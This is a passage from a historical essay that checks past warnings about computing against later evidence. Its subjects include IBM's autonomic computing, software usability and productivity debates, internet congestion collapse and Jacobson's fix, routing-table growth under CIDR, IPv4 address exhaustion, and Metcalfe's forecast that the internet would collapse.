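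Robert Morris, who ran another of IBM's laboratories, joked to Business 2.0 (2002) that "soon everyone will be a systems administrator". People who have installed updates on their family's phones and laptops may feel that this prediction came true.

### The control loop

IBM named its remedy autonomic computing after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. Administrators would set goals, and the systems would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves to meet those goals.

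*The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by Kephart and Chess, describes a design in which each managed resource, such as a database or a server, has a program called an autonomic manager that runs a loop.

1. It monitors the resource and its surroundings.
2. It analyses the measurements to see whether the resource is meeting its goals.
3. It plans a change if one is needed.
4. It executes the plan, and goes back to monitoring.

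All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, including models of how the resource behaves. Kephart and Chess gave the example of an accounting system that installs five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system goes back to its old version. Another program uses the log files and a map of module dependencies to trace the errors to one of the three, then sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the fault.

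A loop also needs a way to choose between competing goals. One of IBM's prototypes shared a pool of servers among several applications. Each application's manager estimated U(s), the value of having s servers, from its current demand and the payments it would earn for fast responses. A central program then divided the servers to make the sum U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … as large as possible. People still had to decide what a fast response was worth, but the program reassigned servers as demand changed.

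Ganek and Corbi expected companies to adopt self-managing systems in stages. Software would first gather information for administrators, then recommend actions for them to approve, then act on its own within agreed limits, and finally act according to business policies.

Some researchers preferred to reduce the labour in a different way. Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing* (2002) reported that David Patterson and others at Berkeley were uneasy about systems that hid their workings from their operators. His group built an email server with an "undo" feature, which let an administrator rewind the system to a point before a mistake, correct it, and replay everything that had happened since. This would make mistakes easier to fix, though no less frequent. For 1,270 users it needed three $180 disks a year, or about 43 cents per user.

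### What IBM built, and what the cloud did instead

IBM acted on its warning. Kephart (2005) reported in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* that by 2005 the company had at least 100 researchers on the subject and had released a toolkit for developers, which Intel used to build self-configuring network services. That year IBM also released two programs that let networks monitor their own performance. Singer (2005) wrote in *Vendors Revive 'Autonomic' Debate* that opinion was divided on whether autonomic computing was the future or old hype.

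Kephart reviewed the first decade in a 2011 talk for IBM. He counted over 8,000 papers and more than 200 patents. Researchers had made good progress on tuning individual components and clusters of servers, but had built few prototypes of whole systems that managed themselves in several ways at once. Work on benchmarks had mostly stagnated. Studies of how people would interact with such systems had never been common, and they stopped in 2006.

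He listed cloud computing, in which companies rent computing from a provider's data centres over the internet, among the trends the field had not anticipated. That is a little unfair to IBM, whose manifesto had described a provider that would serve thousands of customers, automate over 95 percent of its administration, and charge home users about as much as cable television. Drucker, of the switchboard story, had already predicted in the 1960s that computing would become "a public utility" and that only organisations with extraordinary needs would own computers. MH&L reprinted the passage in *Do Morons Make the Manager?* (2014).

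IBM was wrong about how this would come about. It set out to automate the equipment that companies already had, which came from many suppliers and included some servers with hundreds of settings. It thought utility computing could not spread until someone had done this. Google, Amazon and Facebook avoided much of the problem because, as Kephart observed in 2011, they could make do with highly standardised environments.

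Standardisation reduces the labour each server needs. Suppose it takes F hours to work out how to run one kind of server, and v hours to look after each copy. With N copies, the labour per server is h = F/N + v. A company with ten servers of ten different kinds spends F hours on each, while for a provider with 100,000 identical servers, F adds almost nothing to the labour per server. The provider can also afford to spend a great deal on software that reduces v. So h falls as N grows, the reverse of what happened at the manual switchboard.

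### Does the outcome vindicate the warning?

IBM's defenders can fairly say that it called for new approaches and identified the right one, and that Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft started similar programmes.

But most of the fall in h seems to have come from ordinary technical progress rather than from the warning. Kephart acknowledged that IBM and others had been working on self-managing databases, servers and storage for decades before Horn announced the initiative. The cloud companies would have wanted to run their enormous services cheaply even without the manifesto. IBM's own evidence also supported this explanation. Besides the telephone chart, IBM printed one showing that the labour needed to grow 100 bushels of wheat had fallen from 300 hours to 3. The labour forecast was wrong, although the advice that came with it was sensible.

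The forecast about comprehension is harder to dismiss. In 2005 Kephart wrote that even the most skilled professionals might find IT systems impossible to administer "within a few years". Companies kept administering their systems, but many handed much of the work to cloud providers. They may have done this because their systems had become too complex for them to manage, as Kephart and Chess had predicted, or because renting was cheaper.

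## Were computers too hard for ordinary people to use?

Throughout the 1990s, journalists, psychologists and designers warned that computers were too hard for ordinary people to use. Some blamed difficult software for wasting much of what companies spent on computing, and Nielsen thought people might give up on the web. An office worker in the early 1990s could not easily have someone else run a desktop computer, as a company could later do with its servers by paying a cloud provider.

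### The F3 key

*Technology, Economics and Ego Conspire To Make Software Difficult to Use* (Bulkeley, 1991), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a traveller trying to write a letter on a friend's computer. The F3 key brings up help on the traveller's own machine, but on the friend's it produces the message "no define block". The makers of WordPerfect, the leading word processor, had known since 1985 that F3 was the wrong key for help, but they kept it to avoid upsetting existing customers. Companies often found that training someone on a new program took a week of classes and cost $500.

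Much of this trouble came from the variety of programs rather than the difficulty of any one of them. If five programs each have ten different basic commands, a user has to learn fifty, but if the programs share their commands, ten are enough. Apple made developers use consistent commands on its Macintosh. IBM-compatible computers still outsold it ten to one, because they were cheaper and ran more software. Some companies released simpler versions of their best-selling programs, but few people bought these versions.

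Many experts told Bulkeley that software would remain difficult for at least another decade, until computers could understand speech. But software was already getting easier. WordPerfect's makers received one call for help per package sold, half the rate of three years earlier. A consulting firm found that novices using graphical programs, controlled with a mouse and icons, were half as frustrated as people using older designs and taught themselves 23 percent more.

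### Did hard software hold back productivity?

Thomas Landauer, a cognitive scientist, turned the complaint into an economic argument in his 1995 book *The Trouble with Computers*. Companies had bought more and more computers while productivity growth slowed, and he blamed poor design. In the 1997 Scientific American article *Taking Computers to Task*, Gibbs reported that productivity growth in the seven richest nations had fallen from 4.5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1.5 percent.

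There was good evidence that computers wasted time. In a survey of 6,000 people, office workers spent an average of 5.1 hours a week "futzing" with their machines, which included waiting for programs to run and rearranging files. When Microsoft studied people using Windows, nearly half avoided running more than one program at a time because it confused them. Better design could help. After American Express redesigned the screens its staff used for bank authorisations, training time reportedly fell from 12 hours to two, and the time for each task from 17 minutes to four.

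Landauer wanted companies to make this kind of redesign routine by observing users and testing designs on them. Thimbleby (1996) supported him in a review of *The Trouble with Computers*. He wrote that the slowest of twenty expert typists takes about 30 percent longer than the fastest to type a letter, but with word processors the slowest takes six times as long as the fastest. Designers are usually among the fastest, so they can easily underestimate how hard everyone else finds their programs.

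In *Information Technology Spending and Economic Productivity*, the economist Yannis Bakos (1996) agreed with Landauer that computers could be much better, but thought it a simple mistake to conclude that they were unproductive. He cited a study of 367 firms between 1988 and 1992, in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the returns on computers did not fall short and may have been unusually high. Stephen Roach, the chief economist at Morgan Stanley, complained to Gibbs that the study ignored other reasons for the firms' success. Brynjolfsson disputed this, but accepted that rapid depreciation and hidden costs made net returns much lower than gross returns.

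Another possible explanation was that the gains from computers would take time to appear. The economist Paul David had pointed out in 1990 that electric motors did little for productivity growth until more than forty years after Edison installed his first dynamo, partly because factories had to reorganise around them.

David's explanation looked better after 1995. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2005, and about 1.5 percent a year again from 2005 to 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve had concluded in 1997 that computers were unlikely to contribute much more to growth in the coming years. But in 2000 he and his colleague Stephen Oliner attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to information technology,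 counting both its use and improvements in making computers.

The timing does not fit Landauer's argument well. Productivity growth picked up in 1995 though software had not suddenly become simple, and it slowed again just as phones were bringing easier computing to billions of people. Poor usability wasted a lot of working time, but it probably had little to do with the large swings in national productivity.

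### A thousand commands

In 1997 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report on computer interfaces for "every citizen". *Trends In Human-Computer Interaction Research And Development*, a paper in the report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, said poor usability was "disenfranchising and disenchanting users across society". Early users had sometimes welcomed difficult systems because the difficulty kept outsiders away from their craft. By 1997 far more Americans used computers, and large organisations were paying for training instead of usable design, but the training often failed.

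Donald Norman, a psychologist and former Apple vice president, thought the personal computer itself was the problem. In *What's Wrong with the PC?*, a chapter of *The Invisible Computer* (1998), he argued that graphical interfaces merely "sugarcoat" a complex machine. They had worked well on the early Macintosh, whose programs were so small that a user could see every command by opening the menus. But Microsoft Word had 311 commands in 1992 and 1,033 in 1997, and Norman's home computer held almost ten thousand files, most of them meaningless to him.

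Norman gave three reasons for the growth. Manufacturers wanted one machine to do everything, they wanted it to suit everyone in the world, and they had to persuade satisfied customers to buy again. Each new version therefore kept all the old features and added more. He proposed replacing the PC with "information appliances", separate devices each designed for a single activity, such as writing letters or banking.

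### One website an hour

Nielsen's January 1999 warning about the web included a labour calculation of the same form, H = N × h, as the forecasts about switchboard operators. The web had about 4 million sites, and he projected that at its current growth rate it would have 200 million sometime in 2003, an increase of 196 million in five years. The world had about 20,000 professional user interface designers.

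196,000,000 sites ÷ 20,000 professionals = 9,800 sites each

5 years × about 2,000 working hours a year = 10,000 hours

Every professional in the world would therefore have had to design about one site per working hour for five years. Nielsen saw three possible responses: giving people without expertise the means to design acceptable sites, training more designers, or leaving users to put up with bad sites. He considered the last unacceptable because he expected it to make most people give up on the web by 2000, in a "usability meltdown".

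His projection was too high. Internet News reported that Netcraft, which surveys web servers, received responses from 45,980,112 sites in December 2003, less than a quarter of 200 million. Only about 21 million of them were active, judging by the shares in Netcraft's *January 2004 Web Server Survey* (2004). Exponential growth had stopped after the dot-com crash, and there were slightly fewer sites in December 2002 than a year earlier, according to Internet News. Even so, each of the 20,000 professionals would have had to design a site about every five hours to produce the 42 million new ones, which was still impossible.

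The meltdown did not happen, and it is hard to argue that better design averted it, because experts were still complaining bitterly about design in February 2001, after the deadline. eWEEK's *Back to the Drawing Board* (2001) reported their view that people used the internet in spite of its interface because it gave them things they wanted. Users had put up with bad sites, which Nielsen had ruled out. He said then that the PC was too difficult for half the population, though he had a commercial interest in the problem, since his firm charged $175,000 or more for a full redesign.

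People could use the web despite its many unusable sites because they didn't have to visit most of them. Nielsen's calculation gave every site equal weight, but a million unusable sites do little harm if hardly anyone visits them. One consultant told eWEEK about testing a proposed site on eight physicians. Seven stopped using it within 30 seconds and said they would never return, but they could still use other sites. Nielsen himself wrote that "Design Darwinism" would concentrate traffic on the more usable sites. If he had weighted sites by their number of visitors, he would have had much less reason to predict a meltdown.

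Most of Nielsen's remedies arrived, though mainly after the deadline. Programs such as WordPress let people put text into ready-made designs. Websites came to share conventions, including his example of a logo in the upper left corner that links to the home page, but mostly because designers copied one another, not through the international agreement he had wanted. He also proposed ranking pages by quality, with buttons for readers to rate them "really great" or "really bad". Google instead used the links that people had already made between pages, a form of human judgement that was easier to collect. Customer reviews and "like" buttons are closer to what Nielsen proposed.

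The profession grew too, to 1.5 million people in 2022 by Nielsen's estimate, 75 times his earlier figure (UserTesting, *UX 2050*, 2022). But the number of sites grew faster, reaching 1.15 billion in December 2024 (Netcraft, 2024). The number of sites per professional has risen from about 200 when he made his forecast to more than 700 now, so training designers was not enough by itself.

### Odlyzko's doubts about simple devices

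In September 1999 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs made a forecast that has proved more accurate than most. In *The visible problems of the invisible computer*, he agreed with Norman that simple devices would spread, but expected people to be just as frustrated as before.

His main reason was that flexibility and ease of use conflict. A radio is easy to use because everyone knows what it is for, and its makers can hide everything else, but nobody knew yet what people would want from new digital devices. A flexible machine can run programs that its designers never thought of, as PCs did with the first popular web browser, but its flexibility also lets users and careless programmers break it. Customers had usually chosen new features over simplicity, and they valued flexibility even when they didn't use it. Many people never learned to record programmes on their video recorders,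 yet cheaper machines that only played tapes sold poorly.

Odlyzko also pointed out that simple devices can form a complicated system. A middle-class American household had about 40 microprocessors, mostly isolated from one another. He imagined it having 400 that communicated, which could form 79,800 pairs. He repeated a story about Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, a champion of the new appliances, who wanted to make a point to some journalists by printing a paper in the next room. It didn't print there, and Joy eventually decided it had probably printed at his house across town.

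Odlyzko wrote that making technology easier to use would attract new users and developers, who would create new problems. People would still be frustrated, "but at a higher level of functionality".

### How people coped

Graphical interfaces helped because it is easier to recognise a command in a menu than to remember it. Once there were too many files and pages to look through, people could search for them by typing a few words. Shared conventions let them apply what they had learned in one program to others.

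Odlyzko observed that people also relied on only a few programs and a small part of each. He quoted a journalist's remark that everyone wants "a different 10%" of the features in Microsoft's office software. Someone who needed a tenth of Word's commands in 1997 had about a hundred to learn, which helps explain why Word could triple its commands without losing its users.

Phones did more by restricting what programs could do. Odlyzko had proposed that experts administer home devices remotely, test programs before anyone installed them, and keep the operating system strictly separate from the programs. Apple's App Store, which opened in 2008, works much like this. Apple reviews each app, the phone's operating system keeps apps largely sealed off from one another, and updates arrive over the network. Users lose some freedom to change their phones, as Odlyzko predicted, but most seem not to mind.

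Norman was therefore right about simplicity but mostly wrong in expecting people to carry a separate device for each activity. They carry one general-purpose computer with many small programs, each of which does roughly one job.

### Skills and lost time

Between 2011 and 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested how well 215,942 people aged 16 to 65 could use simulated email, web and scheduling programs. *The Distribution of Users' Computer Skills* (Nielsen, 2016) gives examples of tasks at different levels of difficulty. A Level 1 task is to find all the emails from John Smith. A Level 2 task is to find a document about sustainability that he sent in October of last year, and a Level 3 task is to work out what percentage of his emails last month were about sustainability.

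According to the OECD's *Adult problem solving skills*, on average 43 percent of adults scored at Level 1 or below and 26 percent did not take the test, which leaves 31 percent at Level 2 or 3. Nielsen counted all of that 26 percent as unable to use a computer, but the OECD says that 16 percent of adults lacked the ability and 10 percent were unwilling.

These results support the claim that computers were too hard, but only for tasks of some complexity. Most adults in these countries were already online, so many of them must have been managing with Level 1 skills. The test also measured reasoning, and some people would struggle to work out John Smith's percentage even from a stack of paper letters. In its 2023 survey, the OECD replaced it with a broader test of problem solving, partly to avoid confusing computer skills with reasoning. On the new test, 29 percent of adults scored at Level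 1 or below, but the OECD explains that it measures something different, so the lower figure does not show that computer skills have improved.

Evidence on frustration is closer to what Odlyzko predicted. For *Frustration* (2023), Hertzum and Hornbæk asked 234 people to log every frustrating incident during an hour of ordinary computer use in 2021. Participants lost an average of 11 to 20 percent of the hour, depending on whether the researchers treated 33 reports of losing more than an hour as typing errors or counted them as the full hour. Participants in studies published between 2003 and 2006 lost 44 to 50 percent of their time.

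The studies used different methods, which may explain some of the apparently large improvement. One of the earlier studies told participants to report at least three incidents. The other apparently did not, but its 50 participants reported 149, almost exactly three each, so they may have had a similar target in mind. In 2021, participants received a flat £5 and had to write several short answers about each incident, which gave them a reason to report fewer. The "futzing" survey that Gibbs cited also makes a steep fall less likely, since its figure of 5.1 hours is only about 13 percent of a 40-hour week, although the survey counted different things.

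The intensity of frustration hardly changed. The median incident scored 7 out of 9 in 2021, compared with 7 and 8 in the earlier studies. Nielsen discussed the 2021 results on his website, UX Tigers, and called computers "still unacceptably unpleasant" to use.

Odlyzko's explanation fits the evidence less well than his forecast does. If people were frustrated at a higher level of functionality, most of their complaints would be about new and ambitious uses. But about a third of the incidents in 2021 involved systems that were slow, froze or crashed, and Hertzum and Hornbæk note that many of the tasks were simple. New features may still be partly to blame, because newer programs need more computing power and make older machines seem slow. The participants were mostly young and experienced, and mostly used desktop or laptop computers, so the study provides little evidence about phones or about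 the people who found the OECD's test hardest.

### Did the complexity go away?

Some of the complexity went away, at least for users, who had less to understand. They have fewer rules to learn when programs share commands, and one app has fewer ways to break another when a phone keeps them apart.

Graphical interfaces and search mostly hid complexity that was still growing. This often suits users, since few people want to know where their phone stores a photograph. But hidden complexity tends to reappear when something breaks, and then the user may have no way to deal with it. Participants in the 2021 study could not resolve 26 percent of their incidents. Of the incidents for which they said whether the problem had happened before, 84 percent were repeats. One man's email program kept marking his newest message as read before he had read it. He had learned to avoid this by always clicking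 on an older message before he left the program alone, but he had not found out how to stop the program from doing it.

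## How close did the internet come to collapse?

Several engineers warned that the internet would stop working, and parts of it already had. In October 1986, the flow of data between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At that speed, a page of 2,000 characters would have taken almost seven minutes to send, instead of half a second. Jacobson and Karels call this the first of a series of "congestion collapses" on the internet in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

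### How a network fills with copies

Computers on the internet split data into packets and send them through a chain of routers, which pass each packet on towards its destination. When packets arrive faster than a router can pass them on, they wait in its memory, and when the memory is full, the router discards packets. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the receiving computer acknowledges the packets it gets. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again.

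John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, had explained almost three years earlier how this could go wrong. *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) described a chain of events he called congestion collapse.

1. A sudden load, such as a large file, lengthens the queues in the routers, so packets and acknowledgements take longer to arrive.
2. The delay grows faster than the senders can update their estimates of it. Their timers run out, and they send second copies of packets that are still waiting in a queue.
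3. The copies lengthen the queues, so more timers run out.
4. The routers' memory fills up and they start discarding packets, which the senders then have to send again as well.

By this point the network is carrying several copies of every packet and delivering very little. Nagle deliberately pushed Ford's network into this condition and found that it stayed there. Giving the routers more memory would only delay the collapse and make it worse, because longer queues can hold more copies.

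Jacobson and Karels put the same feedback into an equation. If Lᵢ is the average length of the queue during one short interval, then

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

where N is the new traffic and γ measures how much the last interval's queue adds to this one. Suppose that N is 100 packets. If γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 200 packets, and if γ is 0.9, it settles at 1,000. Above 1, the queue grows exponentially until the memory runs out. γ can exceed 1 because a packet left over from the last interval also causes its sender to produce copies.

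The internet had avoided this until 1986 because its main network, the ARPANET, had plenty of spare capacity and its switches could hold back computers that sent too much. Ford's network had neither advantage, so Nagle met the problem first. He also found a way to reduce wasted traffic. When someone typed on a distant computer, each one-byte character travelled in a packet with 40 bytes of addresses and other control information. Nagle's software held back new characters until the other computer had acknowledged the previous packet. Over a link with a five-second round trip, 25 characters typed in five seconds went out in two packets instead of 25. The change took only a line or two of code.

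### Jacobson's repair

Van Jacobson of the Berkeley laboratory and Michael Karels of the university started from the principle that a sender should not put a new packet into a busy network until an old one has left. Existing software often sent a full window of packets, the most it could have in transit without an acknowledgement, as soon as a connection opened. In one of their tests, a transfer that began this way used only 35 percent of the available capacity and sent some of the data five times.

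Controlling congestion first required reliable timers for deciding when to resend a packet. The original timers used only the average delay and could cope with a network at up to about 30 percent of its capacity. At 75 percent, the delay could vary by a factor of sixteen, so senders kept resending packets that were merely late. The new timer also tracked how much the delay varied, and waited for the average plus four times the typical deviation. After that change, a timeout usually meant that a router had discarded a packet, so senders could treat it as a sign of congestion.

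1. It recorded half its current window as a threshold.
2. It cut the window to one packet.
3. It added one packet to the window for each acknowledgement, which doubled the window every round trip, until it reached the threshold.
4. Above the threshold, it added only one packet per round trip.

A sender that loses a packet with a window of 16 therefore sets its threshold at 8 and starts again from 1.

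| Round trip after the loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets in the window | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | … | 16 |

The sender takes 11 round trips to get back to a window of 16 and sends 99 packets in that time, while a sender that ignored the loss would have sent 176. If it loses another packet sooner, say at a window of 12, it starts again with a threshold of 6.

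The window shrinks quickly and grows slowly because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. Jacobson and Karels admitted that their exact numbers were partly guesswork. They called their reasons for halving the window "handwaving" and thought that adding a whole packet per round trip was almost certainly too much.

In a test of the repair, four pairs of machines shared one link, and each pair transferred a megabyte. With the old software, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were retransmissions, and one pair got less than a tenth of its fair share of the link. The new software cut retransmissions to 89 of 8,281 packets, and the four transfers together used the whole link. The test was set up to make congestion likely, but its conditions were close to common practice at the time.

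The repair made each computer slow itself down when the network was congested, using a few lines of code that Jacobson and Karels added to Berkeley's widely used version of the Unix operating system. The routers did not have to change, and no one had to direct traffic. But the repair depends on cooperation. Jacobson and Karels acknowledged that senders could not guarantee one another a fair share of the network, and Nagle had already seen a few badly behaved computers block a router for everyone else. Later versions of TCP use more refined rules but still slow down in response to congestion.

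Nagle's forecast came true, and engineers then repaired the fault he had identified. Fortunately, the internet was still small, so the collapses mostly inconvenienced researchers. In July 1988, routers on its main network listed only 173 networks. A few years later, the list had grown long enough to be a separate concern.

### Too many networks to list

Every router needs a table showing where to send packets for each part of the internet. The table had grown to 8,561 entries by December 1992, almost fifty times its size in July 1988. Fuller, Li and colleagues warned in *Classless Inter-Domain Routing (CIDR)* (1993) that the tables were growing beyond the ability of "current software, hardware, and people" to manage them, and expected this to become critical within one to three years.

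Internet addresses were 32 binary digits long, which allowed about 4.3 billion of them. Organisations received them in blocks of fixed sizes, which made the problem worse. A class C block had room for 254 computers and a class B block for 65,534. An organisation with 1,000 computers could take a class B block and waste more than 98 percent of it, or take four class C blocks and add four entries to every major router's table instead of one.

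Most organizations chose class B address blocks. By February 1992, registries had given out 5,467 of the 16,382 class B blocks, and the number was doubling about once a year. Fuller and colleagues calculated that the rest would run out in about 15 months and that, without action, the routing table would grow from about 4,700 entries to 75,000 in three years. The growth rates behind these forecasts actually imply about 19 months and 57,000 entries, which would still have worried network operators.

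The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, settled on a remedy, CIDR, in June 1992. *Applicability Statement for the Implementation of Classless Inter-Domain Routing (CIDR)* (Hinden, 1993) presents it as a short-term solution. CIDR abolished the fixed block sizes, so an organisation could have a block that suited it. It also let one table entry stand for many networks. Each entry gives the first binary digits of an address and the direction in which to send packets whose addresses begin with them. An entry that gives the first 16 digits covers 65,536 addresses, as many as 256 class C blocks. An internet provider with a block of that size can divide it among hundreds of customers, and only the provider's own routers need separate entries for them.

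A customer that moves to a new provider but keeps its old addresses still needs a separate entry, which routers follow instead of the old provider's more general one. An organisation that connects through two providers usually needs its own entry too. Fuller and colleagues allowed for these cases and estimated that if 90 percent of providers took part, the table would have about 13,000 entries after three years instead of 75,000.

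By January 1993, registries had given out 7,133 class B blocks. Annual doubling would have produced about 10,000, and Fuller and colleagues attributed the difference to the early use of their plan. Over the longer run, the table grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of computers on the internet, according to the University of Auckland's *The apparent BGP4 square law relationships... and their demise*, so a hundred times as many computers needed a table only about ten times as long. Nobody can count the computers consistently any more, so it is impossible to say whether this still holds.

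On 5 December 2026, the routing table had 1,089,146 entries, according to a weekly report on RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list for European network operators. That is about 127 times its size in December 1992, which means it doubled about seven times in 34 years. Between 1988 and 1991, it had doubled every ten months.

The routing table still occasionally causes trouble. Hilliard (2025), in *So am I just excitable?*, warned operators that some routers still in use could hold only 1,048,576 entries. A router that exceeds its limit typically forwards packets using a list that no longer matches the routes it has learned. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a review by the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, put the table at 1,050,000 entries in January 2026, just over that limit. But operators could see the limit coming years ahead and had time to buy routers with more memory. They might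 not have had that time if the table had kept doubling every ten months.

### Running out of addresses

CIDR did not try to solve a third problem, that the internet would eventually run out of 32-bit addresses. Its designers hoped it would allow at least three years to develop a permanent solution. That solution was IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing rules with 128-bit addresses, enough to give every device its own.

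The forecast that IPv4 addresses would run out came true. The central pool of unallocated addresses ran out in early 2011, and the regional registries had largely used up theirs by the end of 2021. Yet most people never noticed, and IPv6 has spread slowly. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) finds that there is still no shared sense of urgency about adopting it.

The reason is that devices no longer each need a public address. A home router, for example, gives each phone and laptop a private address that works only inside the home. When a phone requests a web page, the router replaces the private address with its single public one, adds a number that identifies the request, and records both. When the page arrives, the router looks up the number and sends the page to the phone. APNIC estimates that about 30 billion devices share 3 billion public addresses in this way.

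One drawback of address sharing is that an outside computer cannot normally start a connection to a device behind a shared address, because the router has no record of which device to send it to. Most services now run through large central servers, which suits address sharing, and APNIC says that services that could not work with it have fallen out of use. Nobody knows what people would have built if every device could still contact every other. APNIC also expects that sharing will eventually be unable to keep up with growth, and its reviewer's admittedly cynical guess is that the internet will split into separate parts.

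The forecasters were therefore roughly right about when addresses would become scarce, but they had assumed that each device would need its own. Many devices can share one address, much as the phones in an office can share one number through a switchboard.

### Metcalfe's eleven reasons

Metcalfe, who developed Ethernet, had far better technical credentials than most people who predicted disaster. In his December 1995 column, he wrote that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", a forecast recorded in Elon University's database of predictions. He repeated it in March 1996. In May, *Recent article in US News* (Bonin, 1996) summarised an article in which Metcalfe named July as the most likely month, because the organisers of the Atlanta Olympics planned to put video and sound online.

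Some of Metcalfe's eleven reasons implied that too much traffic would overwhelm the internet, and others that investors and users would desert it. These predictions partly conflict, since a network has less traffic to carry when people leave it. Metcalfe seems to have noticed this. After arguing that there would be no way to pay for the capacity that continued growth would need, he added that there would be no growth, "so no problem".

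He was half right about capacity. He wrote that the internet was intermittently overloaded, citing the rush of traffic after the O.J. Simpson murder verdict, and users did have to wait for pages in 1996. But his claim that TCP/IP, the internet's basic set of rules, dealt badly with overloads was largely out of date. An overload had nearly stopped connections in 1986, and since Jacobson's repair overloads had mostly just slowed them.

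Metcalfe argued that flat-rate pricing, under which customers pay the same however much they use, would never finance enough new capacity. He expected providers to start charging for time, distance and traffic. A reader who graded his predictions on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, gave him partial credit for saying that pricing was slowly changing. That credit now looks generous, because flat monthly charges became the usual way to sell home internet access, and telephone and cable companies later built a great deal of capacity. His argument applies to some extent to mobile phones, since many contracts limit how much data a customer can use.

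He was partly right about security. He predicted that a series of major breaches in early 1996 would drive the remaining productive networks behind firewalls, which block unwanted connections from outside, and so put them "out of reach". Firewalls did become almost universal, but companies kept using the internet from behind them and customers could still reach the companies' public websites, so the internet lost little.

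He argued that people would lose interest if computers failed to deliver video, and that the network would be unable to carry it if they succeeded. The internet of 1996 could not carry much video, as he said, but its growth did not depend on it, because email and simple web pages attracted plenty of people. Video arrived later, when connections were faster, compression was better, and companies stored copies of popular programmes close to viewers.

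His other reasons for predicting a collapse were little more accurate. He expected investors to lose patience in January 1996. The dot-com crash came about four years later, and the internet survived it. He thought local telephone monopolies would have no motive to offer cheap, fast connections. Most homes did stay on slow modems for several more years, but people kept using the web. He also expected an early move to new addressing rules to make parts of the internet incompatible, but as of 2026 that move is still incomplete.

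### How large an outage counts as collapse?

By 1997 Metcalfe was measuring outages in "lapses", each an hour of service lost by one user. A collapse would have been a gigalapse, a billion lost user-hours in a single outage. This definition partly answers Bradner's objection that nobody had defined collapse, although the original prediction had been much vaguer.

The largest outage of 1996 was at America Online (AOL), where 6.2 million customers lost service for 19 hours in August, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*. That comes to 118 million user-hours, about 12 percent of a gigalapse. AOL would have had to be down for almost a week to reach a billion. Netcom, another provider, had 400,000 subscribers and lost service for 13 hours, which comes to about 5 million user-hours. Both totals overstate the harm, because few customers would have been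 online for the whole outage.

Each outage affected one company's customers while other providers kept working, which fits Bradner's view of separate networks with separate problems. The outages also show that individual companies could fail badly, the part of Metcalfe's warning that deserved more attention than it got. With about six billion people online today, an outage reaches a gigalapse in ten minutes if everyone loses service, or in an hour if a billion people do. An outage at one very popular service can therefore pass Metcalfe's threshold while the rest of the internet works normally.

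Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. In April 1997 he appeared before about 1,000 people at a web conference in Santa Clara, California, and offered to eat a slice of a cake decorated to look like the column. The audience booed, according to the Reuter report reproduced by MacMullen (1997) in *Bob gets his just desserts*. Metcalfe then tore up the page, put it in a blender with some liquid and ate the result with a spoon.

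A few days later Metcalfe told the network operators that he had been wrong about the gigalapse, but he said luck had prevented it and added, "I stand by my story." He still wanted providers to cooperate more closely on running the internet, which was reasonable but doesn't make his forecast correct. Luck might explain one year without a collapse, but it is a poor explanation for the many years of growth that followed. Metcalfe had forecast a catastrophic collapse, but he told the South China Morning Post that he had predicted the internet would "slow down and break down occasionally".

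In 1999, Metcalfe again forecast a collapse, this time for 2000, according to Caslon Analytics' *Internet Meltdown*. In 2015 he told The 1995 Blog that eating the column was the best publicity stunt he had ever done (*Prediction of the year, 1995*).

### The exaflood and the lockdowns

Later warnings were mostly about video. Caslon Analytics lists fears that streaming would overwhelm the internet during the 2006 football World Cup, and that the BBC's online programmes would do so in 2008. In January 2007 Bret Swanson, a technology analyst, warned in the Wall Street Journal of an "exaflood", a flood of traffic large enough to measure in exabytes (billions of gigabytes). A year later, Swanson and George Gilder estimated that American traffic could reach 1,000 exabytes a year by 2015. According to the network equipment maker Cisco, global traffic did not pass that level until 2016.

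Nemertes Research, a consultancy, forecast in November 2007 that demand would exceed the capacity of North American access lines by about 2010. It expected "brownouts", in which the internet would slow down without failing altogether. Part of its funding came from a group backed by AT&T, which had an interest in persuading the government that networks needed investment. Odlyzko, who was measuring traffic at the time, found it growing by around 50 to 60 percent a year, with no sign of a surge.

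The effect of traffic growth on total spending depends on how fast the cost of carrying traffic falls. If traffic grows by a fraction g each year and the cost of carrying each unit falls by a fraction c, total spending is multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − c). With traffic growing by 50 percent and costs falling by a third, that comes to 1.5 × 0.67, or almost exactly 1. After four years, providers can then carry about five times as much traffic for the same annual spending. Forecasters who project the growth in traffic but ignore the fall in cost make the same mistake as those who assumed that the labour per telephone call would stay constant.

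The lockdowns of 2020 were a harder test because millions of people began working and studying at home within days, which gave providers no time to prepare. In *The Lockdown Effect* (2020), Anja Feldmann and colleagues found that traffic at a large European internet provider and several exchange points, where networks connect to one another, rose by 15 to 20 percent within about a week. A 20 percent rise would take about eight months at the normal growth rate of 30 percent a year. The networks handled the increase mainly because much of it came outside the evening peak, at hours when the networks had spare capacity.

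Networks also had some help in March 2020, when the European Commission asked streaming companies to reduce the load. Netflix cut its traffic in Europe by about a quarter for a month by lowering its video quality. It is hard to know whether this was necessary. The spare capacity outside peak hours suggests that most networks would have managed without it, though some local connections may have been closer to their limits.

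### Which limits were real?

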